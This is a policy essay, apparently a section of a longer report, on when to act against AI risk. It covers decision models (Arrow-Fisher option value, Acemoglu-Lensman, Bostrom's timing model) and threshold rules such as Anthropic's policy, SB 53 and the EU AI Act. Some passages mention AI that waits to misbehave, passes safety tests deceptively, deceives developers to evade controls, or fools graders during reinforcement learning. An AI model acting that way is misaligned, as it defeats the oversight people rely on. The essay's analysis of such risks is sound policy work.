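Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer decide much. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even food and shelter, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. If basic support for everyone cost the imaginary country 30, only a tenth of its new revenue, even a fairly indifferent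 government might pay for it. The government would be more likely to stop paying if every expense that didn't add to its power put it at a disadvantage against competing states.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring down governments or ruin the AI companies' customers long before AI could run everything. But an interruption wouldn't necessarily be safe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions could accumulate and weaken a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

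Better alignment of individual systems would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of human control, because it could happen even if each system did its job. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly temporary fixes, since countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

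Waiting for obvious harm would be especially risky here. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Voters watching their pay would see good news until fairly late, but they could win lasting protections much more easily while the government still needed their taxes.

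## Acting early or waiting for evidence: the decision models

People who wait until AI is doing obvious harm may no longer be able to stop it, but if they act on every warning, they will spend heavily on dangers that turn out to be imaginary. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have proposed rules for making this choice under uncertainty. The rules can't supply the missing probabilities, but they show which facts matter most, including how long a precaution takes to build.

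### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for acting early comes from environmental law. On 14 June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective environmental protection when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. According to the commentary in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, the principle was the first global statement of the precautionary approach.

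The Rio version is modest because it removes one excuse for delay without telling governments what to do. Applied to AI, it would mean that disagreement over arrival dates is not by itself a reason to put off cheap measures such as incident reporting. It helps much less with expensive measures, because they must also be cost-effective, and nobody can judge that without some estimate of the danger, which is itself in dispute.

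Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and call for regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a principle this strong "leads in no direction at all". Both regulating and doing nothing create risks, so a government that took the principle literally would have to forbid both. For example, a ten-year halt to AI development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay cancer treatments or let a less careful country take the lead, so a regulator who blocks everything that nobody has proved safe would have to block the halt too.

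Sunstein still supports some precautions. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance. His book *Laws of Fear* proposes what a critical review in America Magazine calls an anti-catastrophe principle, which limits regulatory precaution to potential catastrophes. A version for AI would cover only harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, such as extinction or permanent dictatorship, and would leave out most job losses and faulty chatbots.

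This narrower principle is much easier to defend, but it gives no clear answer when either choice could lead to catastrophe. Someone who thinks a halt would let a hostile state gain lasting domination can appeal to the principle as sincerely as someone who fears that AI will escape control. They still have to compare probabilities, or find a course of action that keeps both catastrophes avoidable for longer.

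### Option value

Economists can estimate the value of that second possibility. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overstates the case for irreversible projects.

Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 12 to society. If the valley is left wild, it will turn out to be worth either 4 or 16, with equal chances, so 10 on average. The dam is worth more than that average, but it is permanent, and biologists will know the valley's true value in a year. If the government waits and the valley is worth only 4, it builds the dam a year late and gets 11. If the valley is worth 16, it keeps the valley. Waiting is therefore worth 13.5 on average, compared with 12 for building now. The extra 1.5 comes entirely from being able to act on what the biologists find, so even a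 government that cares only about averages gains by waiting.

The OECD calls this quasi-option value and says it exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the biologists were never going to learn anything more, the government should build the dam today.

The argument also applies to precautions. The OECD points out in its guidance that policy costs can be irreversible too, as when money goes into equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, connects the environmental idea with the same idea in business, where a firm has a reason to delay building a factory until it knows more about demand. A company should wait before publishing a powerful model's weights, because it can't recall them. A government should likewise hesitate before spending billions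 on a facility that would be useless if the danger proved imaginary, or before agreeing to a pause that might become permanent.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should accept an "overwhelmingly strong" case for radical efforts to keep options open. That seems right for cheap preparations, such as training inspectors, but less clearly right for expensive ones, because keeping one option open can close off another. For example, governments that want to be able to halt AI worldwide may need to monitor every large data centre, and they could find the monitoring system hard to dismantle afterwards.

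### A safeguard that takes three years to build

A hypothetical example shows how lead time affects the decision. Suppose highly capable AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years, and is dangerous with probability q. A dangerous AI does harm H unless a safeguard is ready, which prevents all of the harm. The safeguard costs c and takes three years to build. A government can start building it now or wait two years for research that will establish whether the AI is dangerous.

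If it starts now, the safeguard is ready for arrivals in years four to ten, which is 70% of them. If it waits, the safeguard is ready only for years six to ten, or 50%. The expected costs are:

start now: c + 0.3qH

wait: q(0.8c + 0.5H)

Waiting saves the whole of c when there is no danger. The 0.8 is there because in 20% of cases AI arrives during the two years of research, and there is no longer any point in building. Starting now is cheaper when

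0.2qH > c(1 − 0.8q).

If q is 10%, starting now beats waiting for the research only if H is more than 46 times c, but it beats doing nothing once H is above about 14c. So if H is 30c, starting immediately would look best in a study that compared only "build" with "don't build", even though the government would do better to wait for the research.

The worst harms would easily exceed even 46c. If q were only 0.1%, H would have to exceed about 5,000c, or $50 trillion for a safeguard costing $10 billion. That is less than half of what the world produces in a year, and extinction would be far worse. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the safeguard works. If it had only a 10% chance of working, H would have to be ten times as large.

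Waiting also becomes less attractive if the research is unreliable. Suppose the research is right 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, and the government builds only if the research finds danger. The government will then make the wrong choice 20% of the time, either building when there is no danger or failing to build when there is.

| Evidence after two years (q = 10%) | Start now if H is more than |
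|---|---|
| Always right | 46c |
| Right 80% of the time | 26c |
| Worthless | 14c |

The threshold also depends on how long the research takes. It would be 91c if decisive evidence came after one year, and about 24c if it took four. People who want to wait for evidence about AI should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect and when. The argument over whether METR's findings at Anthropic show a feedback loop might be settled in about a year, but nobody has named a date by which researchers will know whether superintelligence would turn against people.

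One might expect a shorter lead time to strengthen the case for waiting, but in this example it makes no difference to the threshold. With a safeguard that takes one year, starting now covers 90% of arrivals and waiting covers 70%. Both figures are better than before, but the gap is still 20 points. This depends on every year being equally likely. Suppose instead that AI has a 25% chance of arriving in each of the first three years, with the remaining 25% spread evenly over the next seven:

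| Start now if H is more than (q = 10%) | Safeguard takes three years | Safeguard works at once |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equally likely | 46c | 46c |
| 75% chance in the first three years | 133c | 19c |

If highly capable AI arrives very early, safeguards that take years will usually be too late whatever the government does, which weakens the case for them and strengthens the case for measures that work immediately. Someone who accepts the earliest forecasts from the AI Futures Project should therefore care less about slow safeguards and more about measures such as restricting what existing models can access. They might still want some slow safeguards in case the forecasts are wrong.

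Waiting makes more sense when a safeguard can be put in place quickly and there will be a clear warning. Suppose an unmistakable sign of danger would appear two years before the AI arrived. A government whose safeguard takes one year to put in place could wait for the sign, protect people in as many cases as if it had started today, and spend nothing if the sign never came. If the safeguard takes three years, the sign would come too late to help. It is uncertain whether there will be a sign, and Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, doubt that people will recognise one in time.

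A government can also spread the cost over time. Suppose designs and permits take up the first two years of building and a tenth of the budget, and the government stops if the research finds no danger. Starting now is then worthwhile if H is above 4.6c, instead of 46c. The total cost of the safeguard is the same, but the government makes most of the irreversible payments after it knows whether the safeguard is needed.

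### Learning about harm as a technology spreads

The invented example is about when to build a defence, but economists have also studied how fast to adopt the technology itself. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

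Society doesn't know whether there will be a disaster, but becomes more confident with every quiet year. In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming it takes 20 years to strike on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector should adopt the new technology once

αN − O > μλη [ O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g₁) ].

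The left side is the sector's gain from switching this year, where O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the loss the sector risks, where μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would strike, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket adds the output lost from the old technology to the damage δ from the new one, minus what the new one still produces. Both amounts continue far into the future, so the formula divides each by the discount rate ρ minus that technology's growth rate, g₀ for the old and g₁ for the new.

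As μ falls and N improves, more sectors pass the test. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later. In one version, where the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, their formula gives adoption by about 3% of sectors after 20 years and 78% after 40. If the technology raises growth to 3.8% instead, the figures are 5% and 30%, and full adoption takes almost 60 years.

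There are two reasons for the counterintuitive result that a better technology should spread more slowly. First, a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Second, when growth is close to the discount rate, benefits many years away count for almost as much as benefits today, so society loses little by waiting a few more years. The result holds only if the damage is large compared with what the technology produces; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

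Companies left to themselves would adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a reasonable safety record.

The model gives a good general reason for caution, but its dates deserve little weight. They depend on guesses such as the 20%, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody knows the right values. The model also requires the growth rate to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in their example. That excludes the explosive growth that worries people like Cotra most. It also assumes a single decision-maker, with no rival who might adopt first.

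A more serious problem is that the model treats ten years without a disaster as equally reassuring however much the technology has changed. But ten safe years with weak AI are weak evidence of what a much stronger system would do. An AI system that waits to misbehave until it can succeed would also produce years without a disaster, and society in the model would relax in response.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast whether it uses the technology or not. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which means expanding the technology and seeing what happens, from learning by waiting. Expanding a dangerous technology may be irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. They recommend that the regulator cap how much the technology can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that no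 other rule has a better worst case, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. Among rules with an equally good worst case, it is also the only one that a regulator would never want to abandon halfway. They assume that the regulator can measure how far the technology has expanded, which is much easier for the number of users than for an AI's abilities.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a simpler version for individual systems. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires an experiment in a "sandbox", meaning limited use under supervision. After an experiment, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. This scheme suits systems whose faults show up in small-scale use.

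*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. This is plausible when a company can afford to pay for the harm. But a company worth $1 trillion that caused $50 trillion of damage could pay for at most 2% of it, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Bostrom's timing model

These models all treat waiting as a loss of output, whereas Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts lives. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient who will die without a dangerous operation and has to decide when to have it, and he rejects the comparison to someone playing Russian roulette.

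His first model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%.

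That alarming number comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised the 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The number also depends on allowing only two choices, launching today or never. Launching later is also possible, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while researchers make the launch safer.

A simplified version of his answer takes one line of algebra. Ignore the years people live before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400, and maximise the chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch. If m is the yearly death rate and p(t) is the risk of launching after t years, that chance is

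e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by the share of people who die, m. It raises the second by the fall in risk divided by the chance of surviving the launch. So people should keep delaying while

(yearly fall in risk) / (1 − p) > m.

Suppose the risk of launching is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. In the first year it falls by 5 percentage points, which is 10% of the 50% chance of a safe launch. With 40 years of life left on average, the yearly death rate is only 2.5%, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk has fallen to about 19%, and another year lowers it by only about 2 points. That is roughly 2.5% of the 81% chance of a safe launch, which no longer exceeds the death rate, so it is time to launch.

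Bostrom's full formula also counts the years before the launch. With a launch risk that starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, a death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

For the same case it gives 9.4 years. About 21% of the people alive at the start would have died by then, but the average person's chance of reaching the other side would have risen from 50% to 64%. His results for other cases vary a great deal:

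| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The delay is longest when safety research makes steady, moderate progress. Very fast progress soon completes the work, while very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. The recommendation in the top row, to launch at even odds of extinction, is hard to accept at first. It follows from counting only people alive today, nearly all of whom would die anyway while the risk fell by half a percentage point a year.

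In Bostrom's 50% case with 10% progress, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Adding a realistic dislike of gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4. The gain in lifespan matters more than these changes. If superintelligence extended the 40 years to only 60, his original formula would give a wait of 19.5 years.

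### When to spend the delay

Bostrom's more detailed model has two stages, before and after someone has built AGI that is ready to launch. He expects safety research to go much faster in the second stage, because researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. He supposes that the risk then falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows. Those 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half. At the 5% a year he uses for the first stage in some scenarios, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

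He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, typically for a few months to a few years. He also shows why it is better to let test results guide the launch date than to fix it in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that keep passing can launch early, though the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, testing lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk from 20.2% to 17.3%.

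The late burst of safety progress is an assumption, though a reasonable one. A bigger problem is that, in the model, AGI is harmless until launch. The incidents of summer 2026 all began inside companies' own tests. Suppose that keeping a finished AGI in the laboratory carries a 1% chance of catastrophe a month, or about 14% over 1.3 years. If the launch risk is 20% at first and the pause halves it, people survive in about 77% of cases with the pause and 80% without it. If the launch risk is 50% at first, the pause still raises the chance of survival substantially, from 50% to 64%. Whether to pause late therefore depends on how well companies can contain the system they are studying. Slowing down earlier avoids some of the danger of keeping a finished AGI in the laboratory.

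An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), also weighs the danger of launching AGI against background dangers. It found that accepting a risk of a few per cent from launching could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder worried that people who care mainly about their own survival could rationally accept much more risk. Better safety techniques might then not make the world safer, because they could persuade such people to launch sooner.

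### Who the timing model leaves out

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today. He writes in the introduction to the forum version that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but set this aside because the paper was already so long. He says he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people matter, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view.

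Including future generations makes the recommended wait much longer. An individual's death doesn't end humanity, so the rule now replaces the 2.5% death rate with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 3.5% a century, or 0.036% a year. With a launch risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the simplified rule then gives a wait of 47 years instead of nine. This assumes that safety research can keep up the same pace for half a century, which is doubtful, but even a much shorter wait would be far longer than Bostrom's.

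One critic commenting on the forum version made the good objection that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose somebody in the year 1500 had offered everyone a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. That is worth 70 years on average, more than most of them had left, so under the simplest version of the model they should have accepted, even though almost certainly nobody would have been born since.

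Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Another commenter mentioned wanting their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that some of these concerns cancel out, since parents who would wait for their children's sake have children who might hurry for their parents' sake. His reply addresses concern for family but not the wish for the world to continue, which he conceded belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

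Even people alive today have conflicting interests, which averages obscure. In the 50% case, the best wait under the simplified rule is about three months for someone with ten years left to live and about 12 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. But they would be accepting the risk on behalf of everyone else, including those who would rather wait. The model estimates what would benefit each group but does not settle who is entitled to decide.

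The model also counts any launch that doesn't kill people as a success. But people could reasonably prefer 40 years of freedom to 1,400 years of life under a ruler who used obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone permanently. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI greatly slowed ageing first, fewer people would die during a delay, so the best delay would be longer.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Still, his slogan about hurrying to harbour is advice about speed, and readers will probably remember it longer than the limits on whose interests the analysis counts.

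### Not knowing how well safety research works

Every row of Bostrom's table assumes that people know how quickly research is lowering the risk, but nobody has measured this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that must make two promises before it knows how productive safety research is. It promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling, and to delay AI by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up.

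In Gan's scenario, the most capable model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's ceiling allows. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times to bring it below the ceiling. At Gan's central estimate, each halving takes about 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work needs at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research were only half as productive as estimated, it would need more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break either its promise to keep danger below the ceiling or its promise to limit the delay to a year.

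This is the lead-time problem again, but with an unknown lead time. Gan proposes that the company first devote all its computing power to safety for a while, then follow its original development path. Because its supply of chips keeps growing, it can follow that path with a smaller share of them. If computing power doubles every six months, a company that once needed half its chips for development needs only an eighth a year later. If research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off but are a poor guide to its size.

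Gan's model also includes transition risks, which come from building a stronger AI, and state risks, which come from the AI already in use. A pause removes the transition risks while it lasts, but the state risks keep accumulating every month. In this model, time that a company spends doing nothing therefore increases risk, and a pause helps only if people use it to make AI safer.

Uncertainty about how quickly safety research will lower the risk can itself be a reason to begin with a delay. Suppose the launch risk is 50%, and research is equally likely to lower it by 1% or by 50% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice is to launch at once in the first case and to wait 3.9 years in the second. A decision-maker who waits one year and then learns which rate is correct has about a 68% chance of being alive after the launch, averaged over both cases, compared with 50% for launching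 immediately. If research turns out to be slow, the year's delay lowers that chance by less than one percentage point.

That calculation depends on people being able to tell within a year whether AI is really becoming safer, and being able to end the delay if it isn't working. Both may be hard, and a dangerous system might also learn to pass the tests people use to judge its safety.

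## Safeguards that apply when a threshold is crossed

A government that can't tell when dangerous AI will arrive can still decide in advance what it will do if a particular sign appears. AI companies have written such rules since 2023, and California and the European Union have since put some into law. By late 2026, AI had come close enough to several of these thresholds to test them, and the signs proved harder to read than the rules imply.

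### The evidence dilemma

After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments commissioned a regular scientific review of AI's risks, the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". AI can gain new abilities quickly, while good evidence about a new danger takes a long time to collect. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may come before there is any protection. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is meant to help policymakers with the same dilemma.

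*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, argues that policy has to produce evidence rather than wait for it. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI and have little reason to publish findings that might lead to regulation. The paper cites the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more evidence to delay rules. It recommends that governments start with measures that bring evidence out, and lists 15 goals, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

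This is a strong argument, because such measures are fairly cheap and improve later decisions whichever way the evidence points. People who would rather wait have particular reason to support them, since in the example of the three-year safeguard, waiting was worth much more when the research was reliable and nothing when it wasn't.

Evidence doesn't lead to action unless someone has decided what to do about it. For example, METR's acceleration estimate for Anthropic is probably the year's most important evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what it was based on, and no law specified what should happen if the answer was "about twice as fast".

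### Deciding in advance

A threshold rule specifies in advance which precautions a developer must take if its model can do a certain thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a company might test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without. Suppose 10% succeed without it and 40% with it. If the company had set its threshold at a 20-point increase, it must now add safeguards before release.

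The rule applies when the ability arrives, whether that is in 2027 or 2050, and is only a small burden until then. People with different timelines can therefore agree to the same rule, including those who think AI will never be dangerous, since they expect that it will never apply.

A rule that requires safeguards once a threshold is crossed depends on the warning sign appearing early enough. Suppose a company sets an early-warning threshold that, at the current pace of progress, comes a year before the danger, and the safeguard takes nine months to build. If AI then starts improving twice as fast, the warning shrinks to six months and the safeguard is three months late. Either thresholds have to move earlier as research speeds up, or safeguards have to be ready before anyone reaches the thresholds.

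Here are three such sets of rules. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the number performed during training measures how much computing power was used to train a model.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy, May 2025 | The company can't rule out that a model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons | Filters against such requests, and stronger protection of the model from theft | The company itself |
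| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Since August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, order them off the market, and fine a provider 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

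Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons, but it could no longer show that the model was below it. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain test, since the filters it added affected few legitimate users.

The laws differ most in their penalties. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion under the European law and $1 million under California's SB 53. However, SB 53 gives companies' own policies some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework. The developer may change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a fine probably also gives developers a reason to promise less in the first place.

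European regulators have more discretion. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has met the threshold, but can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate smaller models it considers worrying. However, the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the incidents of summer 2026 began in companies' own tests. California partly addresses this gap by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

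### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra quotes the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is crossed when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and it is plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

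In August, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

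A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of two, and METR's own estimate of Anthropic's pace three months later had a much larger uncertainty than that. No available measurement can show whether the company was above or below two in July, so the outcome depended on how the uncertainty was treated. Under the standard Anthropic had used for weapons in 2025, a plausible crossing would have counted as a crossing, but in August it counted as "not yet".

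In the company's defense, an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, and METR did think the danger was low. But the doubt didn't last long. At the beginning of November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra read METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

Anthropic's tests had been getting less useful for some time. Its models had passed most of its autonomy tests by February, so that month's risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. Each answer was about 6% of the result, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own tests, and thought the report alone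 didn't establish this. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the best task-based tests had saturated by the second report, and that the company again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

Outside checks also took a long time. METR published its review sixteen weeks after 15 July, the last date the August report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, it would have made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it previously made in more than seven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even the one-month gap before the report came out was long by 2026 standards. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the company's public mission, could have requested an external review and hadn't.

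Anthropic can also change its thresholds. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for a change, since a definition written two years ago may no longer fit how people use the models. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If he is right, people with a product to release will decide at the time whether a threshold applies, which is what setting it in advance was meant to prevent.

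Even a threshold that works as intended only triggers a safeguard; it doesn't ensure that the safeguard works. The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months without anyone at the company noticing.

### Counting operations

The laws avoid many of these problems by counting the operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, and nobody has to interpret a survey. The count also stays the same if a model behaves well only when it is being tested.

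On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts, so these models fall below California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would be at half of California's threshold and five times Europe's.

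Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and someone replying to backslashN points out that the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute. If so, SB 53 applies to Anthropic as a company but doesn't cover many of its models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a more embarrassing example, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

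Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A website hack that hurts no one could easily fall outside both categories, even if a bigger model were involved.

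Anthropic supported SB 53 but called its 10^26 threshold a starting point, and since June it has proposed 10^25, the same as the European threshold. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, but Anthropic already writes long risk reports, so it would find the extra duties easier than a smaller rival would.

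Lowering a threshold based on computing power helps for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in the first year would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in the second, 1.1 × 10^25 in the third and 3.7 × 10^24 in the fourth. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore keep models of that ability above it for about two more years, or less if AI speeds up the search for better methods.

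A lower threshold also covers more models that nobody worries about. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and anyone can now download a better model. Covering these extra models matters little if developers only have to register them and report incidents. For expensive duties, such as protecting a model against foreign intelligence services, it would make more sense to use the operation count to decide which models to test, and then base the duties on the test results.

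backslashN worries more about international agreements, since many proposals rely on watching the largest data centres. If a site takes 100 days to perform 10^26 operations, one a tenth of its size can perform 10^25 in the same time. Inspectors would have to find and watch many more sites, some of them small enough to hide.

### A limit on perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text and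 which Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations, because a company that trains more efficiently gets a lower score and reaches the limit sooner. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a much better basis than most thresholds have. But Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be. As Constantin points out, they also don't say who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

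Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning and is easy to game, and a company barred from improving its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Models learn to fool graders during this training, so a limit meant to keep AI under control could lead companies to do more of it.

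OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz observes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later training and the shift to reasoning improved OpenAI's models enormously. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made nearly all of that progress.

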